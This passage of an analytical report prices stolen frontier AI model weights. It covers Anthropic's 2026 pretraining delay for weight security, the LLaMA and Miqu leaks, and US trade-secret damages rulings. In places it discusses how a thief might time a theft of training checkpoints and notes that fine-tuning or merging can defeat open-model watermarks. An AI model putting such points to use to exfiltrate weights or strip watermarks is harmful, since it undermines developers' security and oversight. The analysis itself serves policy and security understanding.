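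Evidence from Anthropic points the same way but is inconclusive. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. But a company can also progress faster by adding staff and chips, so the 1.9 figure doesn't measure output per researcher.

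As agents take over more work, part of the cost shifts from staff to development compute. An estimate that adds a full payroll from before this shift to a compute bill from after it would count the same work twice.

The agents are weakest at the kind of judgement Meta paid so much for. OpenAI found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers interviewed for the November report said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had no confidence that researchers would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas.

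The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A thief needs engineers for inference, so agents would do less to reduce the thief's remaining staff costs than to reduce the cost of developing a model honestly.

Anyone who can buy access to a good agent can use it to build a competing model, which lowers the cost of replacing the stolen one. Developers can refuse to sell to some buyers, but they cannot cut off a thief who has a frontier model's weights and enough chips to run research agents of the same quality.

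## Anthropic's delayed training run and the value of time

Even a developer with plenty of money, chips and researchers has to wait for a model to train. Copying the weights removes most of that wait, and the months saved have a value of their own. They are hard to price because nobody sells them. Anthropic provided some evidence of their value in late 2026, when it chose to delay a training run by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights from theft, shortly after publishing its accounts for the first time.

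### One delay or two

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. In it, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its defences against weight theft. Anthropic gave no dates, did not identify the model, and did not say whether the delay would postpone the launch, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026).

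Amodei made the second announcement on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key paragraph in full. In it, Amodei gives two main reasons for the delay, which are to secure the weights and to improve alignment, so that the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

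These are probably the same delay. "More than a month" is consistent with "at least six weeks", both statements concern an untrained frontier model, and Anthropic could already have postponed a November run when it filed in late October. But the reports on the prospectus describe the delay as past and mention only theft and intellectual property, not alignment, so it could have affected an earlier model. Anthropic's published statements are consistent with both readings. Treating them as one delay avoids counting the same weeks twice. If they were separate, they total more than ten weeks.

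Amodei's essay describes two other pauses. Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one model during further testing. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) treats these pauses and the six weeks as a single delay in releasing a finished model, but the six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic hasn't started to pretrain.

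Much of Anthropic's work continued during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei as expecting smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Customers could still buy every existing model. Anthropic did, however, move more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. At the company's average staff cost, 100 people cost about $11 million a month, which is small compared with its other spending.

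### The 2026 accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the $1.163 billion it earned a year earlier. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion to $8.945 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). An amended prospectus added the third quarter on 2 November, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact results. The second-quarter compute figure below comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and the first-quarter row is the first half minus the second quarter.

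| Period in 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.731 | 3.3 | −1.667 |
| Second quarter | 11.555 | 5.6 | +0.974 |
| First half | 16.286 | 8.945 | −0.693 |
| Third quarter | 16.956 | more than 5.0 | −0.567 |

The $5.0 billion in the last row covers only the compute that Anthropic rented under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. The company blamed the quarter's loss mainly on that spending and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

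Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. This margin excludes the donations and stock pay. The donations are large enough that the $1.7 billion employee bill used earlier to estimate staff costs could include all of the stock pay, about $1.1 billion.

Anthropic's net losses were much larger, at $80.748 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of these losses came from the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which doesn't affect what a model costs.

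EconoTimes and Forlini both report compute and infrastructure as a single expense, without separating training models from serving customers. The $8.945 billion therefore includes more than development compute. If Anthropic split its computing evenly between the two, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, it spent about $4.5 billion on development in six months, but its actual split may be quite different.

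The prospectus also lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These payments are for future capacity and are not part of the historical cost of an existing model.

### A month of revenue and a month of profit

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $5.65 billion a month. That is an upper bound on what a month is worth to the company, because it would lose that much only if it sold nothing for a month and saved no costs as a result.

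The 15% adjusted margin gives a lower figure, about $850 million a month. This assumes that all costs disappear along with the sales. But Anthropic would still have to pay its staff and honour its chip contracts, so a month without sales would cost it more than $850 million. Cash flow gives a similar result. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at $3.9 billion for the first half, or $650 million a month.

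The estimate depends heavily on the choice of margin. Without the adjustments, Anthropic lost about $190 million a month in the third quarter, which taken literally would mean that closing would save it money.

At these rates, six weeks are worth between $1.2 billion and $7.7 billion. But both figures are for the whole business, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay. It postponed only the additional sales from its next model, which were still some time away. If that model would have raised revenue by 20%, or $1.13 billion a month, a six-week delay would lose about $1.6 billion of revenue, or $230 million of profit at a 15% margin. The 20% is invented, but the example shows that the lost profit could be well below the $1.2 billion lower bound.

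The cost could be lower still because chips that aren't pretraining a model can serve customers, which might let Anthropic rent less of the expensive short-term compute. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post also asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the weeks on post-training anyway. But the cost could also be higher, because a company that falls behind can lose customers for longer than the delay. Competition is already affecting prices, and price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

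Investors didn't seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced, though one day's price change isn't enough to distinguish the delay's effect from that of other news.

### What the delay bought

Even if the cost of the delay were known exactly, only part of it could be attributed to protection against theft. Anthropic also wanted time for alignment work, and Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the rules he wants lawmakers to adopt. Better security will also protect later models, so its cost is a joint cost shared with them.

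A rational owner would accept a delay if:

**Cost of delay ≤ fall in chance of theft × loss from theft + value of the other aims**

Assigning half of the invented $230 million cost to security gives $115 million. If the extra security lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, the decision makes sense when a theft would cost Anthropic at least $1.15 billion. If it lowers the chance by only 1 point, a theft would have to cost at least $11.5 billion. Nobody outside the company knows what reduction it expected, so outsiders can't use the delay to work out how much Anthropic thinks its weights are worth.

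This formula also measures the owner's loss, whereas a watermark has to outweigh the thief's gain. A thief who copies Claude doesn't acquire Anthropic's sales. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months. A thief would have to win such customers with a stolen product, and selling it openly would let Anthropic test it for a watermark.

### How many months a thief gains

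The time saved depends on how soon the thief could have had an equally good model without stealing:

**Months gained = months until an equal model would be available anyway − months needed to get the stolen one working**

An equal model becomes available when the thief finishes building one or when somebody else releases one for free, whichever happens first.

A thief saves the least time if it is a developer that already has the data, the recipe and the chips, and only needs to do the final run. Anthropic's prospectus says frontier training takes "weeks or months", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). DeepSeek pretrained V3 in a little under two months, and the midpoint for GPT-4.5 was about four. Two to four months is a fair range for the time this thief saves.

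Full development takes longer, but release dates are a poor guide to how much longer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November, but the projects must have overlapped, since it can't have developed each model in a month. An established laboratory without the recipe might need, at a guess, six months to a year, with a few months for experiments, two to four months for the training run and some time afterwards for testing. A newcomer needs longer, as xAI did when it took about two years from its founding to Grok 4.

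Few newcomers would have to wait two years for a model of a given quality, though, because free open-weight models keep improving. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months. Because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, that lead roughly indicates how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

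Amodei's range is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he had a reason to stress how short the lead is, since a short lead makes six weeks look like a larger sacrifice. He may also have been including closed Chinese models, in which case the open-weight lag is somewhat longer. Still, the range is plausible. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, and larger open models should be closer. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley suggested that Chinese developers are starting to fall further behind because American companies have made distillation harder.

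For late 2026, six months seems a reasonable central estimate and twelve a high one. The table uses that range, counted from the day the owner finishes the model.

| Thief | Months to build an equal model | Months until a free one appears | Most that theft can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival at the frontier | a few | 6–12 | a few months |
| Developer with data, recipe and chips | 2–4 | 6–12 | 2–4 months |
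| Established laboratory without the recipe | 6–12 | 6–12 | 6–12 months |
| Newcomer | about 24 | 6–12 | 6–12 months |

Stealing the model saves the newcomer no more time than it saves the established laboratory. The newcomer would have needed at least twice as long to build the model, but it could have waited and downloaded one instead.

### When the advantage runs out

A stolen model loses its advantage when an equally good one is free, as happened to Meta's leaked LLaMA. From then on, an honest competitor has the same thing without the legal risk, and it has no watermark to worry about. The thief's remaining time is therefore:

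**Months of advantage = lag − age of the model when stolen − months needed to get it working**

If the lag is eight months, a thief who steals a model two months after its completion and takes a month to set it up has five months left. If the lag is six months, the same thief has three. If the thief also needs two months of training and testing to remove a watermark before daring to offer the model to customers, only three of the original five months remain, regardless of how much the chips cost.

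The formula also helps explain why an owner would postpone pretraining, and not just the release, for security reasons. Developers save copies of the weights throughout a run, and the later copies are already valuable. A thief who takes one of these, or the finished model before its release, gets the longest possible advantage.

A stolen frontier model is worth the most per month at the start, because its lead over free models is largest on the first day and narrows with each new open release. If the model initially earns a thief $10 million a month more than the best free model would, and this advantage falls evenly to zero over eight months, the total is $40 million, compared with $80 million if the advantage stayed constant.

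For a commercial thief, extra profit is the right measure of this value. Extra revenue would overstate it, because the thief has to pay for chips to serve customers. The pay of researchers who would otherwise have spent those months catching up belongs under staff costs, and including it here too would count it twice.

### What months are worth to a state

A government may steal a model to use it for intelligence work, cyberattacks or weapons research rather than to sell anything. In these areas, a few months' lead can have effects that last after the lead is gone. For example, once spies have copied a rival's secrets, the later release of an equally good free model doesn't undo the damage. Export controls on chips may also leave a state with no legitimate way to gain that time.

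Both sides of the American debate about slowing AI treat the lead over China as a strategic resource. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build advanced AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research to pause while governments negotiate, because making the technology very safe would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. If talks failed, he would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China. A theft that cut the lead by several months would take away time he wants to use for safety, a loss that companies' profit margins don't include.

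A month could also become more valuable to everyone if AI speeds up AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which would mean a month now brings as much progress as two did a year or so ago. Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration. It has also decided to keep each newly trained frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days, a restriction a thief could ignore. But the thief would need a great many chips to run the model as a research workforce, and a state short of chips for training is probably short of them for this too.

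Governments can be slow to use what they steal. If open-weight models lag the frontier by six to twelve months, an army that needs a year to test a stolen model and build it into its systems could have downloaded an equally good one before the stolen one was ready to use. An intelligence agency that can start within a week would get nearly the whole advantage.

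## The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

In March 2023 somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA models online, and in January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral was leaked too. Neither was the best model of its day, but the leaks are useful cases because outsiders got the weights and little else, and many of them published what they did with them.

### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, a member of the message board 4chan uploaded a file that let anyone download the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing with researchers.

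For researchers Meta would have approved, the LLaMA leak saved only the wait for access. It mattered more to people Meta would have refused, and to companies, since the licence ruled out commercial use.

### Thirty-six days or five months

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists the GPU-hours for each model. The table uses a rate of $2 per GPU-hour, which DeepSeek assumed for V3.

| Model | Nvidia A100 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
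|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 82,432 | $0.16 million |
| 13 billion | 135,168 | $0.27 million |
| 33 billion | 530,432 | $1.06 million |
| 65 billion | 1,022,362 | $2.04 million |
| All four | 1,770,394 | $3.54 million |

Prices for A100s varied widely that spring. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a report by university researchers on a chatbot they built from LLaMA, implies an hourly price per chip of about $1.56 if the cloud company could take the chips back at any time, and $5.20 at the ordinary rate. At those prices, the four runs would cost $2.8 million and $9.2 million, respectively.

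A cluster of 2,048 GPUs could do all of this work in 36 days. But the team estimated that it had used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop the models, which gives:

**Development multiple = (2,048 × 150 days × 24 hours) ÷ 1,770,394 = 4.2**

The paper's energy figure implies a slightly lower multiple, 3.4. It puts development at 2,638 megawatt-hours, which is only 6.0 million GPU-hours at the power rating and data centre overhead the paper uses. Either development took closer to four months than five, or the chips didn't run at full power throughout. Both multiples are close to MiniMax's 4 and well below OpenAI's 10.

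Some of the extra time went to things other than experiments. The hours listed for the largest model almost exactly match what 1.4 trillion tokens would take at the training speed the paper quotes, so they probably leave out crashes and restarts. The five months would include those, as well as testing, idle chips and a variant that the team trained to follow instructions. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that training another model with 65 billion weights took about 100 days, plus 30 more to deal with sudden jumps in the training error. At the same rate, interruptions would explain only 11 of the 114 days that LLaMA's final runs leave unaccounted for.

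At $2 per GPU-hour, the five months of computing cost $14.7 million. The paper has 14 authors. If they all worked on LLaMA full time for that period, at the median pay Cottier and colleagues assumed for GPT-4, they cost another $1.9 million. All the training text was publicly available. Repeating the whole project would have cost about $17 million.

Few competent laboratories would have needed to repeat all of it, though. The paper describes the data sources, design and learning rates, so a laboratory that trusted it could have trained only the largest model, for about $2 million. In March 2023, the weights saved a competent laboratory between $2 million and $17 million, probably closer to $2 million.

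Most people who downloaded LLaMA could never have paid either amount, so multiplying $2 million by the number of downloads would be meaningless.

### Chatbots for a few hundred dollars

LLaMA was a base model, so the leaked versions couldn't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Others soon did this cheaply.

| Model | Reported cost | Result its makers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 13 March | Under $500 for data, under $100 for training | Won 90 comparisons with an OpenAI model and lost 89 |
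| Vicuna, 30 March | About $300 for training | Scored 92% as high as ChatGPT |
| Koala, 3 April | About $100 for training | Matched or beat ChatGPT with users more than half the time |

The Koala row comes from SemiAnalysis' *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, which reproduces an internal memo by a Google researcher. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe the first of these models in *Alpaca*. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them for three hours on eight A100s, which shows how little it cost to turn LLaMA into a chatbot. They did not need the leak to do this, and they asked Meta for guidance before releasing their own weights.

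Training Vicuna took eight A100s for a day, or 192 GPU-hours. Meta had used 700 times as many for the final training run of the LLaMA model that Vicuna started from. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who worked on Alpaca, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA itself (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023).

The reported results probably overstate how good Alpaca and Vicuna were. Alpaca's five student authors judged its answers themselves, and GPT-4 graded Vicuna's answers to 80 questions in a test that LMSYS called non-scientific. Both models were also trained on answers from OpenAI's models, so they may have matched the style of those answers better than the substance. The low prices are accurate, but they exclude what Meta paid for pretraining and what OpenAI paid for post-training.

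People also made LLaMA cheaper to run and fine-tune. According to the memo's timeline, by 12 March somebody had it working, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. Another programmer then released software that could fine-tune the model within hours on one gaming graphics card, using a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. By 18 March, a third had the model running at a usable speed on a MacBook, after rounding each weight to 4 bits.

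From this, the memo's author concluded that free models would overtake those of Google and OpenAI. SemiAnalysis disagreed when it published the memo, and the best closed models are still months ahead. The author was more convincing in calling Meta the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving Meta's design for free and Meta could use the results. Meta's loss from the leak therefore did not equal outsiders' gain.

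### The release of Llama 2

Meta itself removed most of the leak's value on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, by releasing Llama 2 free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that pretraining the new family of models took 3.3 million GPU-hours, or $6.6 million at $2 an hour. The paper points out that other companies don't have to pay this cost again because the models are open.

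The leaked model's lead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, shrank and then disappeared. The largest LLaMA scored 63.4, nearly 19 points above GLM, which scored 44.8 and was the best open base model in the original paper's comparison. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with instruction training, came closer at 55.1. By July another open base model, Falcon, had reached 55.4, which cut the lead among base models to 8 points. The largest Llama 2, which anyone could download legally, then beat the leaked model by 5.5 points with a score of 68.9.

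For a company that could accept Meta's terms, the saving from using the leaked weights fell from millions of dollars to nothing that day. The chatbots built on those weights also lost value, because Meta released versions of Llama 2 that it had trained for conversation using human ratings. The saving fell much more abruptly than the steady decline assumed earlier for a stolen model's monthly advantage.

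The leaked model with 33 billion weights kept a little of its value because Meta held back the version of Llama 2 with 34 billion weights, not having had time to test that version's safety. Someone whose computer could handle 33 billion weights but not 70 billion had to choose between the leaked model, which scored 57.8 on MMLU, and a legal one with 13 billion weights, which scored 54.8.

### What Mistral confirmed about Miqu

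On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. It used Mistral's prompt format, and people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the model was his company's, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model.

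Mensch did not say how Mistral had identified the customer. It could have used a watermark unique to each customer, download records, or a confession, so the case is weak evidence that watermarks catch leakers. It does show that an owner that can trace a leak, by watermark or otherwise, might not try to get its model back. Mistral left the files online, and Mensch edited the model's page to suggest that the poster "might consider attribution".

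The leak saved its users less than the size of the model suggests. Mistral had started from Llama 2, which Meta had already paid to pretrain and released for free. Mensch said that Mistral's further pretraining ended the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. Llama 2 had come out only ten weeks earlier. Mistral hasn't published the size of its cluster, but every thousand GPUs running for the full ten weeks would have cost $3.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

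Mistral had also released a strong free model, Mixtral, before the leak. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral on most measures in early tests by users. Some users compared Miqu with GPT-4, mainly because of its result on one test, EQ-Bench. On MMLU, Miqu scored 75.5, compared with 86.4 for GPT-4.

### What a compressed copy withholds

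Quantising a model means rounding its weights so that they take less space. miqudev, in *miqu-1-70b*, posted three versions.

| Version | Size | Share of a full 16-bit file |
|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 25.5 GB | 18% |
| 4-bit | 41.4 GB | 30% |
| 5-bit | 48.8 GB | 35% |
| 16-bit, not leaked | about 138 GB | 100% |

Five bits can represent 32 different values, while 16 bits can represent 65,536. The files also store scaling factors for small groups of weights, which reduce the rounding error but can't restore the discarded detail. Nobody outside Mistral can measure exactly how much the rounding degraded the model, because only Mistral has the original weights.

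The lost detail matters most to anyone who wants to train the model further, because training makes many tiny changes to the weights and usually starts from a 16-bit file. Another Hugging Face user soon converted the 5-bit version to 16-bit. The new file was the right size but still contained the rounded numbers, and its answers only roughly matched those of the 5-bit version.

The converted copy was good enough for most purposes. It scored 75.5 on MMLU, well above the 68.9 that Meta reported for Llama 2, though different groups ran the two tests. A third user fine-tuned the copy and reported a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a larger model made by stacking overlapping blocks of the converted copy's layers. Compression therefore kept users from getting the original's full quality and exact weights, but it didn't stop them from building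 on the model.

Judging by their descriptions, these users weren't trying to remove Mistral's watermark. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that changes like fine-tuning and merging defeat existing watermarks for open models. If Mistral's was no sturdier, some of these copies may have lost it at no extra cost to their makers.

### The bills that remained

Holders of either leak still had to pay for chips. The 5-bit Miqu fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which costs about $17,500 a year at $2 an hour. The 16-bit copy needs at least two. Old hardware can be far cheaper to buy. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tested a later Llama model with 70 billion weights on 16 second-hand V100s, which cost around $60 each, or less than $1,000 in total. However, the V100s caused nearly ten times the carbon emissions of H100s for the same amount of text, and almost all of their emissions came from electricity.

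A leaked frontier model would be harder to run. K2-Horizon's flagship takes up 758 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Two such servers would cost $280,000 a year at the same price. An honest developer would pay the same amount, so this cost doesn't reduce what the thief saves.

Fine-tuning was a minor expense in both cases. However, Alpaca and Vicuna were simple chatbots that cost a few hundred dollars, and a company that wanted a product as good as ChatGPT would have had to spend much more on post-training.

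Legal risk depended on who was using the weights. Meta sent GitHub, a code-sharing site, a takedown request claiming that one user's copy infringed its copyright, and the copy went offline. Whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled. According to the Google memo, suing individuals is impractical, and people could share LoRA files without sharing Meta's weights. A company has more to lose because it has assets and must sell its product openly. Even a 10% chance of having to pay $20 million is an expected cost of $2 million, as much as the final training run for the largest LLaMA cost.

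### Thefts since then

A news search covering 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed leak or theft of a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since a careful thief would keep the file private and a victim might not notice the theft or might not disclose it.

The nearest case also involved Mistral. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of the company's source code and training data and threatened to publish them unless somebody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. The report doesn't mention weights. If the thieves got none, then unlike Miqu's users they have material that could help to train a model but would still have to pay for the whole training run.

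## How courts value avoided development costs

A company that steals a trade secret avoids the cost of developing it, and the owner can sue for that amount in US courts. Owners have won such awards in cases over hospital software, insurance software and glass, but federal appeals courts disagree about when to allow them and how much of the owner's spending to count. None of the rulings below involves model weights, so applying them to a stolen model takes some guesswork.

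### What an owner can claim

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that others can't readily obtain by lawful means. Weights that a developer keeps private appear to qualify. A court can issue an injunction, which is an order to stop using the secret, and can also award compensation:

**Compensation = owner's loss + thief's gain not already counted in that loss**

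Lawyers call the thief's gain unjust enrichment, which may be profit the thief made with the secret or avoided costs. In *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd. v. the TriZetto Grp* (2023), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described avoided costs as what the owner had to spend on research and development and the thief didn't. A court can set a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, it can add punitive damages of up to twice the compensation.

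### How $306 million became $140 million

Epic Systems makes health-record software for hospitals. Between 2012 and 2014, employees of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company with a rival product, downloaded about 1,600 documents from Epic's customer website without permission. Tata used some of them to make an 11-page spreadsheet comparing the two products, as part of a plan to sell its own in the United States. A jury awarded Epic $140 million for the benefit Tata got from the spreadsheet. The Seventh Circuit upheld that award in 2020 (opinion reprinted in Epic Systems, 2021), applying Wisconsin law, whose rule on compensation closely matches the federal one.

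Epic's expert first counted the cost of every software module that the stolen documents described. The trial judge rejected this because the evidence didn't show that Tata had used them all. The expert then counted only the modules reflected in the spreadsheet, which had cost Epic $306 million. He subtracted the cost of code that Tata never received and the value the technology had lost with age, which left about $200 million. Tata's expert objected that engineers in India cost 30% to 40% less. The jury awarded $140 million, which equals $200 million less 30%.

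Each adjustment moved the figure away from Epic's historical cost and towards Tata's replacement cost. The appeals court also refused to restore $100 million the jury had awarded for other stolen information, because Epic hadn't shown that Tata used it. By this reasoning, a thief who copies five models but runs only one would owe development costs only for the model it ran.

A California jury took a simpler approach in a dispute over components for chip-making equipment. Three senior engineers left Comet for its competitor XP Power with thousands of files, and delivered complete designs in nine days. Comet's expert used the company's internal cost codes to add up its spending on each secret, and assumed that all the confidential information was valuable to XP. The jury awarded Comet $20 million in compensation, even though XP hadn't yet released a product.

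In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), two of three Ninth Circuit judges overturned the verdict because the trial judge had wrongly required XP to prove that the secrets were easy to obtain lawfully. If a new jury finds that XP could readily have worked out some of the designs from patents or rival products, it will have to exclude the cost of developing those designs from the damages. For a stolen model, the equivalent would be the cost of experiments whose results are already public.

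In the same case, Comet asked for $6 million for one design and $11.1 million for another that shared some of its development work. The jury awarded $15 million for the first and nothing for the second, apparently to avoid charging XP twice for the shared work.

The judges said less about failed experiments. A method like Comet's probably counts their cost, because engineers are likely to charge failures and successes to the same codes. The dissenting judge, who would have kept the verdict, listed records of the designs Comet had explored as part of one stolen secret. A thief who takes only a model's weights doesn't get such records, and could cite the deduction for code that Tata never received to argue that the experiments shouldn't count either. The owner could reply that the thief would have needed many of the same experiments to produce an equally good model. The owner has the better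 argument if the court is estimating replacement cost, but only for failures that a competent rival couldn't have avoided.

### When the owner still has the secret

TriZetto makes software for health insurers and sells installation and upgrade services for it. A jury found that Syntel, a former subcontractor that competed for the service work, had misused 104 of TriZetto's trade secrets. TriZetto had spent more than $500 million developing the software. Its expert counted only the spending from 2004 to 2014 that customers hadn't funded, and estimated that Syntel had avoided $285 million in costs. The jury awarded the full $285 million.

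The Second Circuit threw out the $285 million award under the federal Act. Syntel's only proven gain was $823,899 in profit from one job, which cost TriZetto $8.5 million in lost profit. TriZetto's secrets had not become public, its software was worth more than before, and an injunction barred Syntel from using the secrets again. The judges concluded that TriZetto had suffered no compensable harm beyond the lost profit, so the award would be a windfall. They did not rule out awarding avoided costs in other cases, such as when a thief builds a competing product or destroys the secret's value.

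TriZetto later recovered much more than $8.5 million. According to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in $70 Million Trade Secret Verdict*, a second jury awarded it nearly $70 million because competition from Syntel had pushed down TriZetto's prices.

Other appeals courts have been more generous to owners. In 2022 the Third Circuit upheld an award of avoided costs to the manufacturer PPG under Pennsylvania law, although the thief had gained no commercial benefit from the secrets. MoloLamken's *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (2026) puts those costs at $8.8 million, which the trial judge tripled to $26.4 million.

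Tata lost again in the Fifth Circuit's *Computer Sciences v. Tata Consultancy* (2025), a case over life insurance software. The judges upheld $56 million in avoided costs and ruled that an owner need not prove further measurable harm. They reasoned that a thief who avoids $1 million in costs and keeps using the secret is $1 million better off, so making it pay $1 million only removes the advantage. The Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal in June 2026, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist* reports, so an owner's chance of recovering avoided costs depends partly on where it sues.

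If a developer sells access to its model, a thief might argue that it owes only the normal price of access. A May 2026 ruling makes that defence harder. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit ordered a new damages trial in the software company Versata's case against Ford, and held that trial judges can't automatically limit an owner to amounts based on past licences.

Judges also disagree about whether a court can make a thief pay avoided costs and also bar it from using what it developed. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that an honest developer who had paid $56 million would have a finished product. It therefore let Tata use the software it had developed with the stolen secrets, but still barred it from using the secrets themselves. Judge David Hamilton disagreed in a separate, non-binding opinion in the Comet case, where he argued that paying for past savings doesn't give a thief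 a licence for future use.

Stolen weights are both the secret and the product, so a thief would probably have to delete them on either view. The Fifth Circuit's approach might let the thief keep a different model it had trained using the stolen one.

### Counting profit and saved cost once

Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, spent years trying to match Motorola's digital models and had no working prototype, according to the Northern District of Illinois' *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2025). It then hired three Motorola engineers, who brought source code and thousands of technical documents with them. Hytera's new radios contained parts of that code, including the same minor errors.

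| Finding under the federal Act | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hytera's profits, May 2016 to June 2019 | $135.8 million |
| Hytera's avoided research and development costs | $73.6 million |
| Motorola's lost profits | $86.2 million |

The jury added Hytera's $135.8 million in profits to the $73.6 million in development costs it had avoided, and awarded $209.4 million. The trial judge later removed the avoided costs, and the Seventh Circuit agreed in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024) that the award had counted the same money twice. Hytera's profits were high partly because it hadn't paid for the research. If it had paid the $73.6 million and sold the same radios, it would have made $62.2 million, so handing over the full $135.8 million already takes away the saving.

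Motorola's own lost profits can be added to Hytera's avoided costs, however, because lost sales and saved research are different things. The owner is entitled to whichever of these is larger:

**Thief's profits = $135.8 million**

**Owner's lost profits + thief's avoided costs = $159.8 million**

A thief can reduce an award of its profits by proving that its own work contributed to them, but it can't reduce an award of avoided costs that way. Motorola hadn't appealed for the extra $24 million, so the award stayed at $135.8 million, plus twice as much in punitive damages. The judges agreed with the Second Circuit that avoided costs are available when the theft causes the owner harm beyond lost profits. They found such harm here because Hytera had used the secrets to develop its own product.

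Avoided cost can be very different from the value of a secret. Judge Hamilton's example is the Coca-Cola recipe, which its inventor perfected in a few months. In the Comet case, Comet's expert said XP expected well over $100 million in profit from the new products, compared with $20 million in avoided costs. The two can also be close. In the insurance case, the expert estimated Tata's avoided costs at $56.2 million and its expected profits from the theft at $55.5 million.

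### A head start in months

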